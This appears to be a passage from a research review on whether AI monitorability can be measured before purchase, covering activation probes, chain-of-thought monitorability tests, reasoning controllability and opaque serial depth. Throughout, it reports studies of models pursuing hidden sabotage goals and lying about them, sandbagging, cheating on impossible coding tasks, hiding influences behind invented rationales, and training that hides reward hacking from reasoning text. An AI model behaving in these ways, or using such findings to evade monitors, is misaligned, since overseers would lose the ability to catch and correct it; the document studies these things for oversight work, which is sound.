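The table also shows that the score can be unstable. If Pythia 1.4B had stopped training at 134 billion tokens, Carmichael would have classed it as having a healthy signal. Pythia 1B's score rose by 0.04 in the last tenth of its training, even though its predictions hardly changed, so a vendor's update could also shift a model's score.

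### Does observability help in choosing a model?

Carmichael proposes that a developer with several trained models could compare their observability as well as their capability before deployment. In high-stakes fields such as medical question answering, he would measure observability alongside speed and accuracy. "Architecture selection is a monitoring decision", he writes. Whether this is good advice depends on how many more errors a monitor catches in a model with a higher observability score.

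He tested this by setting a confidence monitor and a probe to the same flag rate and counting the errors that only the probe flagged. He defined an error as any token whose loss is above the median, so half of all tokens are errors.

| Model | Observability | Errors only the probe flags, at a 5% flag rate | At 10% | At 20% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral 7B | 0.313 | 7.3% | 11.4% | 14.5% |
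| GPT-2 124M | 0.288 | 6.9% | 10.8% | 14.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.255 | 6.1% | 9.8% | 13.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.214 | 6.3% | 10.4% | 13.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.093 | 5.9% | 9.7% | 12.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.091 | 3.8% | 8.4% | 11.6% |

At a 20% flag rate, all six models end up between about 12% and 15%, whatever their observability. That is roughly the "one in eight" errors that Carmichael gives as the practical benefit of monitoring activations. But a monitor that flags tokens at random would do nearly as well. If it flags a share f of all tokens, it also flags a share f of the errors that confidence missed, so the share of errors that only the random monitor flags is

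f × (1 − c),

where c is the confidence monitor's catch rate. For GPT-2 at a 20% flag rate, Carmichael calculates that this comes to 13.0%, against 14.9% for the probe. Out of every 100 errors, the probe finds about two more than random choice.

He gives the random figure only for GPT-2, but we can calculate a minimum for all the models. Half of all tokens are errors, so a confidence monitor that flags 20% of tokens can catch at most 40% of the errors and misses at least 60%. A random monitor with the same flag rate would catch 20% of those missed errors, or at least 12% of all errors. Llama 3.2 3B falls below that minimum, and Llama 3.1 8B only just reaches it.

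The probes do better when they flag fewer cases. At a 5% flag rate, by the same reasoning, a random monitor would score between 4.5% and 4.75% (the upper figure assumes that confidence is no worse than chance). Mistral's 7.3% is about one and a half times that, so the probe would be of some use to staff who can review only a few cases. But observability is still a poor guide to the size of the benefit. Llama 3.1 8B, which supposedly has no usable signal, reaches 5.9%, almost as much as Qwen 2.5 7B at 6.1%. A buyer who chose Qwen over Llama for its higher observability (0.255 against 0.093) would catch two more errors in every thousand.

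Carmichael also tested probes trained on Wikipedia, without further training, on three sets of questions, including MedQA, which comes from US medical licensing exams. The instruction-following version of Qwen 2.5 7B got 40% of the MedQA questions wrong, and at a 20% flag rate the probe alone flagged 13.4% of those wrong answers. Carmichael did not calculate the figure for a random monitor, but at this error rate it would be between 10% and 16%, so the result does not show that the probe is any better than a random one. On the same test, the figure for the probe on Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini was only 4.1%, although that model has one of the highest observability scores (0.300).

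The probes do little or no better than chance at detecting confident, fluent falsehoods, the kind of error that a hospital should probably fear most. Carmichael tested them on such falsehoods among answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. He measured each probe's AUC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen bad case a higher score than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and the three models had 0.499, 0.556 and 0.568. If a model learned a wrong dose in training and stated it fluently, this monitor would probably miss it.

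The measurement depends heavily on how the probe is trained, so two honest auditors could easily reach opposite conclusions about the same model. For the smallest Qwen 2.5 model, a probe trained on fewer than 450 tokens per activation scored about 0.15, which would count as no signal, while one trained on 600 tokens per activation scored 0.215. Probes trained on Wikipedia kept 45% to 75% of their score on ordinary web pages, but when Carmichael trained probes directly on those web pages, most found no signal.

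Carmichael works alone, but he has published his code and results so others can check them. His largest model has 32 billion parameters, a fraction of the size of the leading open-weight models, and he says nobody knows whether the signal persists in the most advanced models. His study is good evidence that models differ in a measurable way, but weak evidence that a buyer should act on the difference he measured.

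### When reading the answer is enough

The small gain in Carmichael's catch rates fits a wider pattern. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, gave models a list of premises and a conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and the rest had a single change that made them invalid, such as an added "not" or two swapped names.

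The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, answered YES every time, so its accuracy was exactly 50%. A linear probe on its activations separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.964. The model's output favoured YES less strongly when the conclusion was invalid, so the strength of its preference for YES over NO, which Villuri and his colleagues call the margin, also separated them, with an AUC of 0.887. Moving the cut-off between YES and NO, which changes one number and needs no access to activations, raised the accuracy from 50% to 81%.

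The probe's advantage in AUC shrank as the models grew, from 0.076 for the model with 0.6 billion parameters to 0.010 for the 4-billion model and 0.008 for the 8-billion model. Most of the information the probe detected about the larger models' answers was already in their output probabilities.

A small difference in AUC can still matter for monitoring. The 4-billion-parameter model got 82 of the 1,200 answers wrong, and the probe gave the correct verdict on 52 of them. The probe's overall accuracy was 95.0%, which implies that it also disagreed with about 30 correct answers. A monitor that flagged every disagreement would send about 82 cases for review, or 7% of the total, and catch 63% of the errors. Flagging the answers with the smallest margin might work nearly as well and would be simpler.

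When the models had to write their own conclusions, visible features of the text were enough to predict whether the answer was correct. For the 4-billion-parameter model, a classifier using ten such features, such as length and completeness, had an AUC of 0.947, compared with 0.818 for a probe of the model's activations. These models mostly failed by writing fragments, which anyone can spot. A hospital's model is more likely to write a complete, fluent note with one wrong number, so this result may not apply there.

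The probe had its largest advantage in a test that offered no such clues. The smallest model read a short list of moves on a grid and had to judge whether a given end point was right. The probe's AUC was 0.704, and the margin's was 0.587. On longer routes, which the model could not follow, the probe found almost nothing either. Villuri and colleagues used artificial tasks and models of at most 8 billion parameters, so their exact figures are a poor guide to commercial products. Their method is more useful to a buyer because it shows which cheaper monitors a probe has to outperform to be worth paying for.

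### Probes for sabotage, danger and harmful requests

The strongest recent results for probes concern deliberate misbehaviour. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 163,016 labelled transcripts to detect statements that a model has reason to believe are false. They then tested the probes on AI agents doing software tasks, some of which they had instructed to pursue a hidden side task as well. After each step, they asked the agent a question, such as whether it had done anything the user did not ask for, and the probe read the agent's activations at the reply.

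The probes improved as the models got larger, up to Qwen3.5-397B, which has about twelve times as many parameters as Carmichael's largest model. When each monitor wrongly flagged 1% of the innocent steps, the best probe on Qwen3.5-397B caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the harmful steps than Kimi K3, a large Chinese model that read a record of the agent's actions. That advantage is far bigger than any in Carmichael's study.

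Some of it may come from the design of the test. Kimi K3 saw neither the agent's reasoning text nor its standing instructions, while the agent's activations can carry traces of the order to pursue a side task. An agent that decided on sabotage by itself might leave weaker traces. A monitor that also read the reasoning text would be harder to beat, but Hollinsworth and colleagues deliberately left that text out because they expect it to become less reliable.

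They also studied eight versions of a model that researchers had trained to pursue a secret goal and to deny it. The text of a denial doesn't show whether it is a lie, because the same words can be true from one version and false from another. The probe had a median AUC of 90.8%. Asking the model whether it had been truthful, and comparing the probabilities of "Yes" and "No", gave 91.3%. Once again, the output probabilities contained the information the probe found, even though the model's actual answer was a lie.

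McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes to recognise conversations in which a mistake could do serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. On Llama 3.3 70B, the probes' average AUC was above 0.91. But when the monitors wrongly flagged 1% of harmless conversations, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones, and the best language model reading the text caught 55%. One probe classed a question about leaving through an emergency exit with a food delivery as high-stakes, apparently because of the word "emergency". Probes needed about a millionth of the computation of the language models they matched, and McKenzie and colleagues suggest using a probe as a first filter that passes uncertain cases to a monitor that uses more computation.

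### A different property for each target

If readability were a single property, a model that scored badly for one target would tend to score badly for others. Llama 3.2 3B is a useful test because Carmichael found almost no signal in it. In *Beyond Linear Probes*, Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the same model to recognise harmful requests. They scored the probes by F1, which combines the share of harmful requests caught with the share of flags that are correct and has a maximum of 100.

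| Model | F1 of a linear probe for harmful requests |
| --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 27B | 88.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 86.7 |
| Qwen3 30B | 85.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 83.2 |

Llama 3.2 3B comes last, but it is less than five points behind a model nine times its size. A hospital that rejected it for its observability would be rejecting a model in which a simple probe detects harmful requests quite well.

The two studies measure different things, so this does not settle the matter. Any text filter can read a harmful request in the user's message, and Oldfield and colleagues did not subtract what the text already shows, whereas Carmichael does subtract confidence. Their result shows that a probe can work on Llama 3.2 3B, but not that the model's activations reveal more than the message does. A model can have a low observability score and still allow a good probe for harmful requests, and a buyer might want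 to know about both.

Better evidence comes from comparing two targets within the same model. In *Model Internals Speak Volumes*, Dimofte, Bau and colleagues (2026) looked for a way to predict, without training a probe, where in a text one would work. They used the Jacobian lens, which translates a model's activations at an intermediate layer into the words the model is inclined to produce. They defined a topic's loudness as the logarithm of the total probability of all the words related to it. For directions of movement, these words include "left", "right" and "up".

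They tested it on two models navigating small mazes. On gpt-oss-20b, a linear probe for the model's next move was right 75% of the time at the 20 loudest points of each reasoning text and 66% of the time at random points, compared with 25% for guessing. The loudness of words about the maze's layout was almost uncorrelated with the loudness of direction words (about 0.04) and did not predict where the next-move probe would work. Activations that reveal one thing about a model's reasoning may therefore reveal little about another, even within a single text.

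Dimofte and colleagues found that the choice of position mattered more than the choice of layer, which also bears on Carmichael's low scores. He searched every layer of the models but averaged over all positions in the text. Llama 3.2 3B could have a useful error signal at a few important tokens, such as the number in a dose, and still get a low average. Nobody has checked this. The evidence from Dimofte and colleagues is limited to two models, one kind of maze and one target that the probes could read well. Their probes for the maze layout worked badly, which they attribute to their own design, so they could not test whether loudness predicts readability for a second target.

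The effect of model size also depends on the target, so larger models are not always easier to read. Carmichael's signal stayed about level as Qwen 2.5 models grew but collapsed in larger Llama models, while Hollinsworth and colleagues' probes improved with size. In Villuri and colleagues' tests, larger models had more readable activations, but the advantage of reading them over reading the output nearly vanished.

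Results for different targets may still share a common factor. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that every type of probe did much worse on the smallest model of each family, perhaps because those models had a weaker grasp of what they were doing, and a probe cannot find a belief that the model does not have. A proper test would train probes for several targets on each of the same 20 or so models, with the same controls throughout, and check whether the models rank similarly for each target. Carmichael leaves open whether probes for other targets would collapse in the same models.

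Until someone runs that test, a buyer should assess the readability of a model's activations separately for each target. A hospital that wants to check drug orders would need several hundred past orders with known mistakes. The probe would have to catch more of them than output confidence, a second model reading the order, or random selection, with each method flagging the same share of orders.

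## Measuring how much a model's written reasoning reveals

A monitor can read reasoning text without a probe, so researchers measure how much the text reveals by checking what a reader can work out from it. The most thorough set of tests is in *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, December 2025), which has 13 evaluations covering 24 test environments, according to OpenAI. In each test, one model does a task, and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what the first one did. The monitor may see only the reasoning text, only the actions and answers, or everything.

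### Three kinds of test

To grade the monitor's answers, the researchers need to know what the first model actually did, which they find out differently in each kind of test.

Intervention tests make one change to the question, such as adding a hint, and ask the monitor whether the change influenced the answer. Suppose a hint points to B, and a model picks B in 20% of runs without the hint and 50% of runs with it. The hint then accounts for about 30 of every 50 B answers, or 60%. Nobody can tell which ones, so the monitor gets a full score for detecting the hint's influence if it reports that influence in at least 60% of the B answers.

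Process tests use problems with few possible solutions, such as a maths problem that requires a certain theorem. Experts list the solutions in advance. If the model answers correctly, it must have used one of them, unless it found a solution the experts missed. The monitor has to identify the steps the model took.

Outcome-property tests rely on a property of the model's output that researchers can verify. In one test, the model gets a coding task with a condition that should be impossible to meet. If its code passes all the checks anyway, the model must have cheated, and the test measures whether the monitor detects the cheating.

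*Evaluating chain of thought monitorability is still an open…*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong by researchers who worked with the released tests, argues that only the outcome-property tests show how well a monitor detects misbehaviour. That is fair for sabotage, but hospitals also worry about poor judgement. If a model recommends antibiotics because the patient asked for them, an intervention test is the natural way to check whether its written reasoning would reveal this.

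### The g-mean² score

OpenAI summarises a monitor's performance as

g-mean² = TPR × TNR.

The true positive rate (TPR) is the catch rate, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of innocent cases that the monitor does not flag. The name comes from the geometric mean of the two rates, which is the square root of their product.

Suppose a model does 200 coding tasks and cheats on 40 of them. A monitor flags 36 of the 40 cheating runs and 40 of the 160 honest ones. Its TPR is 36/40 = 0.9, its TNR is 120/160 = 0.75, and its g-mean² is 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675. A monitor that flags every run or no runs scores 0, and one that flips a coin scores about 0.25.

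The score does not show which kind of mistake a monitor makes. One with a TPR of 0.75 and a TNR of 0.9 also scores 0.675, but the two would give a hospital very different amounts of work. With 40 errors in 1,000 cases a day, they would do this:

| Monitor | g-mean² | Errors caught | Correct cases flagged | Total to review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TPR 0.9, TNR 0.75 | 0.675 | 36 | 240 | 276 |
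| TPR 0.75, TNR 0.9 | 0.675 | 30 | 96 | 126 |

A hospital whose staff can review 130 cases a day could use only the second monitor. METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) uses a method closer to what such a hospital needs. Its monitor scores each run from 0 to 1, and METR sets the cut-off so that the monitor flags 5% of innocent runs. Catch rates for different models can then be compared at the same false-alarm rate.

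### How far models differ

In its 2025 tests, OpenAI found that in almost every setting, monitors did far better when they read the reasoning text than when they saw only actions and answers. Models that reasoned for longer were usually easier to monitor. The comparison included three models from other companies whose full reasoning text was available: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Kimi K2 Thinking and a small DeepSeek model. The very low result on sycophancy came from a single task, Scruples.

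Asking the model a follow-up question, such as whether it had meaningfully used the hint, made it easier to monitor. Most of the benefit came from the reasoning the model wrote before replying, so a customer who sees only replies would gain less from this method.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, contains the most detailed comparison of two commercial products. Astra scored lower than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, for most text lengths, both when the monitor read only the reasoning text and when it read everything. Astra scored higher when the monitor read only actions and answers, though OpenAI judged that part of this improvement was not very meaningful.

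Astra's reasoning text scored lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's mostly because Astra wrote less, and sometimes wrote nothing or almost nothing. When OpenAI compared texts of equal length, the gap largely closed in several environments. Comparing texts of equal length helps researchers find the cause of the gap, but a hospital should compare the models at the settings it would use. At medium reasoning effort, Astra wrote much shorter texts than GPT-5.6 Sol and scored lower in almost every environment.

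One remaining gap, relevant to hospitals, appeared in a set of health questions called Patient Opinion. OpenAI's intervention shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning text contained what looked like an independent rationale. The monitor therefore had trouble detecting the influence, even when the reasoning was long. But Astra's final answers mentioned the influence more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did, so a monitor checking for this failure should read the answer as well as the reasoning.

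A lower monitorability score does not make Astra the more dangerous model. OpenAI reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. What matters to a buyer is the number of failures that nobody catches:

missed failures = cases × failure rate × (1 − catch rate).

If a model fails in 10 of 10,000 cases and its monitor catches 80% of the failures, two go undetected, the same number as for a model that fails in 5 of 10,000 cases and has a monitor that catches 60%. But it is hard to estimate failure rates from flags, because a model that is harder to monitor may get fewer flags for the same behaviour. OpenAI has other evidence that Astra follows restrictions better, so the improvement is probably real, but we can't tell how large it is from the flags alone.

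### Wrong labels and small samples

The coding tasks show how hard it is to establish what a model did. The suite sets an "impossible" limit on a program's length by dividing the length of a known solution by a randomly chosen number. In one task, the known solution had 1,317 characters and the limit was 96. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, an open-weight model, wrote a correct solution in 93 characters. The suite would label that run as cheating and penalize a monitor that correctly reported no cheating.

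The LessWrong post describes 750 runs of these tasks. The model passed all the checks in 72 of them, and Connor, one of the researchers, read those 72 and sorted them by whether the model had really cheated. In the version with a time limit and an explicit instruction not to cheat, all 14 passing runs were honest solutions. In the versions with a length limit, the monitor's score rose by about 17 percentage points when the researchers counted only unjustified cheating, so a difference of that size between two models could come entirely from how the runs were labeled.

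Noise can distort intervention tests. Even if a hint has no real effect on a model's answers to a question, the hinted answer will by chance be more common with the hint about half the time. The monitor then loses marks for missing an influence that never existed. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, report that this misled them. During one training run, a model mostly stopped sandbagging (deliberately underperforming), so its score on a sandbagging test reflected random variation and its monitorability seemed to fall.

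They now split the 30 runs with the hint and the 30 without it. They use 60% of each set to decide whether the hint has a clear effect on a question and the other 40% to calculate the score. In theory, this lets through only two or three of every 100 questions on which the hint has no effect. When fewer than 10% of the questions remain, they don't report a result.

This makes each score more trustworthy but leaves little data. The LessWrong researchers ran a hint test on three DeepSeek models with 500 questions from a maths benchmark. They repeated the selection on 100 random draws from the runs, and only two to six questions per model passed every time. Different questions pass for different models, so two models' scores on the same test may be based on different questions. For outcome-property tests, OpenAI requires only three cases of the behaviour, and with exactly three, the catch rate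 can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%.

### The choice of monitor

A score also depends on the monitor, and OpenAI found that reasoning models were better monitors when they reasoned for longer. For the Astra comparison, OpenAI used GPT-5.6 Sol to monitor both models, including itself. That may have helped GPT-5.6 Sol's score, although OpenAI does not report testing this.

OpenAI's staff examined some of the unexpected results and found that the monitor was often at fault. In a test of whether a model asks for consent before taking certain actions, most of the misses they reviewed came from disagreements between the monitor and the program that set the labels, some of them over which file operation needed approval. In the coding tasks, the monitor wrongly flagged GPT-5.6 Sol for cheating because the model's reasoning mentioned temporary shortcuts that it later removed.

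Models might also influence their own scores. OpenAI asked Astra to be more monitorable in some runs of the coding tasks and less monitorable in others. The catch rate fell when Astra was asked to be less monitorable, but it did not rise when Astra was asked to be more monitorable. This is mildly reassuring for buyers, who have more to fear from a score that is too high than from one that is too low.

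### Solving problems without writing

Researchers also use three simpler measurements that don't require a monitor or any misbehaviour. The first is no-CoT capability, or how hard a problem a model can solve without writing any reasoning text. If a plan is too hard for a model to work out in its activations, some of the work has to appear in text, where a monitor might find it. To measure this, researchers turn off the model's reasoning and ask for an immediate short answer, such as a number, so that the model can't write out its working in the answer instead.

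UK AISI measures a maths problem's difficulty by how long it would take a strong competition student. In September 2026, according to OpenAI, AISI put Astra at 30.9 minutes and GPT-5.6 Sol at 3.6. In its December results, AISI put Astra at about 40 minutes and every earlier model it had tested at 6 or less, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Both figures for Astra estimate problem difficulty, and the model itself answers far faster.

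No-CoT capability shows how much reasoning a model could leave out of its text. Most models write down far more than they need to, so it doesn't show how much they actually leave out. Astra's short and empty reasoning texts suggest that this capability is starting to matter in practice, though they don't prove that it caused the omissions.

How much the measure matters also depends on the task. Working out a dose for a 20 kg child takes one multiplication, which even the earlier models could probably do without writing anything, so a hospital never had any guarantee that the reasoning for such checks would appear in text. The rise from 6 minutes to 40 matters more for an agent that has to plan a long series of actions. But the tests cover only maths, and nobody knows how well a result in maths predicts the ability to plan a fraud without writing the plan down.

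### Control over reasoning text

CoT controllability is how well a model can follow instructions about what its reasoning text may contain. A model with little control over this text would struggle to keep anything out of it, so a monitor has more reason to trust what it reads. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* introduced CoT-Control, a test with more than 13,000 tasks. Each pairs a question from an existing benchmark with an instruction, such as to reason only in lowercase letters. The score is the share of reasoning texts that comply.

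The 13 models in the original study scored between 0.1% and 15.4%. Models often wrote in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction, then continued to break it. Larger models had somewhat more control, but longer reasoning reduced it. Further training on maths reduced one small open-weight model's score by more than a factor of ten.

Those results soon became outdated. Because longer texts are harder to control, OpenAI compares its newer models on texts of similar length. Among texts of 750 to 1,250 tokens, the scores were:

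| Model | Share of reasoning texts that followed the instruction |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

The increase appeared in all three sets of questions and all eight types of instruction. In a separate test by UK AISI, Astra followed the instruction in 93% of cases. According to 凤凰网, AISI's December results show the same trend across recent models, although models still have difficulty following an instruction when their reasoning runs to tens of thousands of words.

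Controllability is an early warning rather than a measure of monitorability. A model's ability to write in lowercase on request does not show that it would hide a mistake or want to. AISI tested models under explicit instructions and did not report how often anything similar happens in ordinary use. A low score does not guarantee monitorability either, because reasoning text can omit what drove an answer without the model deliberately controlling it. Skill at following instructions precisely probably contributes to a high score, and a hospital may want a model with that skill.

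Taylor and colleagues began tracking such properties after AISI warned in May 2026 that the foundations of oversight were likely to erode. Their December results also indicate that monitors given only a model's actions have become less reliable in adversarial tests.

### Opaque serial depth

The remaining measure concerns a model's design rather than its behaviour. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) of Google DeepMind introduce it in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* to make precise the idea that long calculations have to pass through written text. They define opaque serial depth as the length of the longest calculation a model can do without an interpretable step. They count only steps that have to happen one after another, because a model can do a huge number of operations in parallel without increasing its depth.

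They illustrate the calculation with a tiny network that has one input, two layers of four units each and one output:

1. Each unit in the first layer multiplies the input by a weight and then replaces any negative result with zero. That takes 2 steps.
2. Each unit in the second layer multiplies four numbers by weights (1 step), adds them in pairs (2 steps) and replaces a negative result with zero (1 step). That takes 4 steps.
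3. The output multiplies four numbers by weights (1 step) and adds them in pairs (2 steps). That takes 3 steps.

The depth is at most 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. This is an upper limit because a different arrangement might compute the same result in fewer steps, and finding the shortest one is usually impractical.

The same method gives limits for real models. For Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model, the limit is

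11,322 + 20 × log₂(T),

where T is the number of tokens in the text. At 131,072 tokens, log₂(T) is 17 and the limit is 11,662. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 steps. The smallest Gemma 3 model, with one billion parameters, has a limit of 4,490.

These limits assume that people can read each token the model writes. If a model passed its activations forward instead of text, it could run many passes in a row without producing anything interpretable between them. A thousand such passes through a model like Gemma 3 27B would allow a calculation of more than 11 million steps.

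The result therefore depends on what counts as interpretable. DiffusionGemma is a Google model that drafts a whole stretch of text and revises it repeatedly. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) puts its depth at 28.6 times that of the corresponding ordinary Gemma model if its intermediate drafts are not counted as interpretable, but only 1.1 times if they are. A buyer who saw only one figure would misjudge how much the result depends on that judgement.

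Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) propose a more specific rule for that judgement in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*. Text counts as an interpretable step only if the model first learned to produce it by imitating material that people can understand. The developer must also not have added new kinds of output, such as raw activations, or changed the model to treat its words as code for something else. Anyone who knows the design and training plan can apply this rule before training starts, which is not true of any test described so far.

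The drawback of this simplicity is that ordinary further training doesn't affect the measure, even if it makes the reasoning text unreadable. Depth also limits only how many steps a model can take in its activations, not how much it achieves with them, so the measure can miss large differences between models. Sheffield and colleagues quote OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the depth of its current models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Yet the maths that Astra solves without writing is almost nine times as difficult as the maths that GPT-5.6 Sol solves that way.

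Depth has also grown slowly in open-weight models and mostly follows the number of layers, so measuring it would rarely help a hospital choose between two models of the usual design. It would help the hospital notice a model of a very different design that could do much more of its reasoning without writing it down. Sheffield and colleagues recommend it as a complement to monitorability tests and no-CoT tests.

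### Which tests a buyer could run

Most of these measurements require the full reasoning text or control over whether the model writes any. The buyer of an open-weight model has both. With a closed model, the answer depends on what the vendor shows:

| Measurement | Open-weight model | Closed model with hidden reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's test suite, monitor reads the reasoning | Buyer, for the released tests | Vendor, or an institute or auditor with access |
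| Same suite, monitor reads only actions and answers | Buyer, for the released tests | Buyer, for the released tests |
| No-CoT capability | Buyer | Vendor or an institute, unless customers can turn reasoning off |
| CoT controllability | Buyer | Vendor, or an institute or auditor with access |
| Opaque serial depth | Buyer, using DeepMind's free software | Vendor, or anyone it gives the design to |

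Even professional evaluators can lack the access they need. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had access to Astra's reasoning text for two days before release. It had never had access to GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning, so it compared Astra with the older GPT-5.5. Customers cannot repeat AISI's maths test, because OpenAI has no current plans to let them run Astra with its reasoning turned off.

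Running the public tests also takes skilled staff. Guan and colleagues released most of their datasets and the code for the score, but left out tests that use private or restricted data. The accompanying program is only an example of how to run an evaluation, and OpenAI does not support it.

A hospital might learn more from a small intervention test of its own. It could take 100 old cases and make a second version of each, adding a line that says the patient expects antibiotics. Running each version 30 times would produce 6,000 answers, which is affordable for short notes. The hospital could first measure how often the added line changes the recommendation, which is possible with any model. If it can read the reasoning text, it could then check whether a monitor detects the line's influence, with the same monitor and false-alarm limit for every model.

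## Whether a score at purchase predicts what is caught in use

A hospital that tests several models and buys one may use it for years, on patients and notes that were not in the tests. The test scores help only if they have predictive validity, meaning that a monitor catches errors more often in use when the model scored better before purchase. Nobody appears to have checked this directly, which would require following a set of models from purchase into use and counting the errors that monitors missed. The evidence is indirect and concerns what can go wrong between purchase and use.

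### Inputs that differ from the test cases

The best evidence on changing inputs comes from *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), which describes how Google DeepMind trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial product, to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. DeepMind trained most of the probes only on short inputs, then tested them on other kinds, including attack requests buried in very long stretches of ordinary code and attacks that another model had reworded as part of a story.

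| Monitor | Attacks missed in short prompts | Attacks missed in long inputs | Harmless long inputs flagged | Reworded attacks missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear probe, averaged over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 47.6% |
| Attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 43.4% |
| Attention probe also trained on long inputs | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 35.5% |
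| Probe that scores short windows of text | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 20.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro reading the text | 16.0% | 13.4% | 0.2% | 33.9% |

The first probe missed about one attack in seven on short prompts and nearly all attacks on long inputs, so testing it only on short prompts would not have predicted how it performed on long ones.

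A probe that averages its scores across tokens can miss an attack in a long input. Suppose the probe gives each of the 50 tokens in an attack request a score of +4 and flags any input whose average is above zero. It flags the request by itself, because the average is +4. If the same request sits in 900,000 tokens of code that score −1 each, the average is almost exactly −1, and the probe doesn't flag it. The activations still contain evidence of the attack, but averaging dilutes it.

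Kramár and colleagues found two ways to fix this within the probe. The first was to score every window of ten tokens and keep the highest score, so that harmless text elsewhere cannot dilute the attack. Keeping the highest score can cause false alarms, though, because a long input has hundreds of thousands of places where one could occur. Two designs that kept the highest score of any single token flagged 44% and 82% of the harmless long inputs. The second fix was to train on long inputs, which worked about as well but made training 22 times as expensive.

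They also had the window probe decide the clear cases and pass the uncertain ones, about 8% of the total, to the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination had a lower error rate than either monitor alone, though the error bars were wide. None of this solved the problem of deliberate evasion. The window probe missed 26% of the attacks that built up over several turns of conversation and 42% of the reworded ones.

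These probes looked for harmful requests, not for the model's own mistakes, so the percentages do not apply to drug orders, but the mechanism does. If a hospital tests its monitor on one-page notes and later gives the model whole patient records, the monitor could miss most of the mistakes it would have caught before, even though the model is the same. The hospital should include its longest and most unusual notes in the test. An easier aid is to add a prompt about the task before reading the activations. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) found that this improved probes considerably, especially when training data was scarce or the test inputs differed from it.

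### New versions of the model

A probe's weights are tied to particular activations, so it depends on the model keeping its information in the same place. Nothing guarantees that a new version will. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, prove that, under certain technical conditions, two models that always give the same outputs have final-layer activations related by

**h**′ = A**h** + **t**,

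where A is a matrix that can be inverted and **t** is a fixed shift. The models can therefore behave identically while storing the same information in different coordinates.

Updating a model can break a probe even if the model's answers stay the same. Suppose the old version has two activations, 3 and 1, and the probe subtracts 2 from the first and flags the case if the result is positive. The score is +1, so the probe flags the case. The new version gives the same answer but computes the two activations in the opposite order. The old probe now reads 1 instead of 3, so its score is −1 and it no longer flags the case. A probe that read the second activation instead would work as well as the old one did before the update.

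An update can break a working probe even if the model stays just as readable. Someone then has to train a new probe or translate the old one. Lee and Kondor moved safety monitors from Qwen-7B to Mistral-7B, a model from a different company, without any labelled examples for Mistral. Their method aligns only the activation directions that a chosen set of probes can detect, and it shows where that set fails to cover what a monitor needs. This could reduce the work of an update, because a hospital would not have to label hundreds of orders again to build the new probe, though it would still need some labelled orders to check that the translated probe worked.

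Carmichael's Pythia scores suggest that an update can also change how readable a model is, even to a newly trained probe. *White Box Control at UK AISI* reports a similar problem with detecting sandbagging. The researchers were surprised by how much both their white-box and black-box methods deteriorated when they moved to a larger model and a harder task. Their probes got worse again when they trained models to sandbag instead of prompting them to, and the size of the drop varied between models.

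In *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor and colleagues make a broader forecast from 25 expert interviews, a literature review and their own analysis. They identify more than twenty ways in which current oversight methods could degrade, and conclude that the foundations of those methods are likely to erode unless developers intervene. Some of these changes would make a score at purchase almost meaningless. For example, if a model kept updating its parameters between sessions, there would be no fixed version to test. They did not measure how fast any of this happens, and the experts disagreed about several of the mechanisms, including the extent to which models will use concepts that people do not share.

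In his summary of the report, Taylor lists drift in models' internal representations among the things he most wants researchers to measure. He wants to know whether concepts change during further training and whether that makes it harder to build good white-box monitors afterwards. The report recommends that developers state which properties their safety claims depend on and keep measuring them, so that safety arguments do not "silently expire". The same advice applies to a hospital that chose a model for its monitorability. UK AISI warns that some loss of oversight could go unnoticed because developers do not routinely track many of the relevant properties.

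### Training that hides what it penalises

Further training can make reasoning text look better while a monitor catches less. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the safety report on the model of that name, estimates what happens when training puts pressure directly on a model's reasoning text. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the passage, which describes a small run that was not part of any production model:

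| Measure | Change over the run |
| --- | --- |
| Features of the model's solutions associated with reward hacking | Up 26% |
| Hacking-related terms in the reasoning text | Down 61% |
| Share of reward hacks that the model did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

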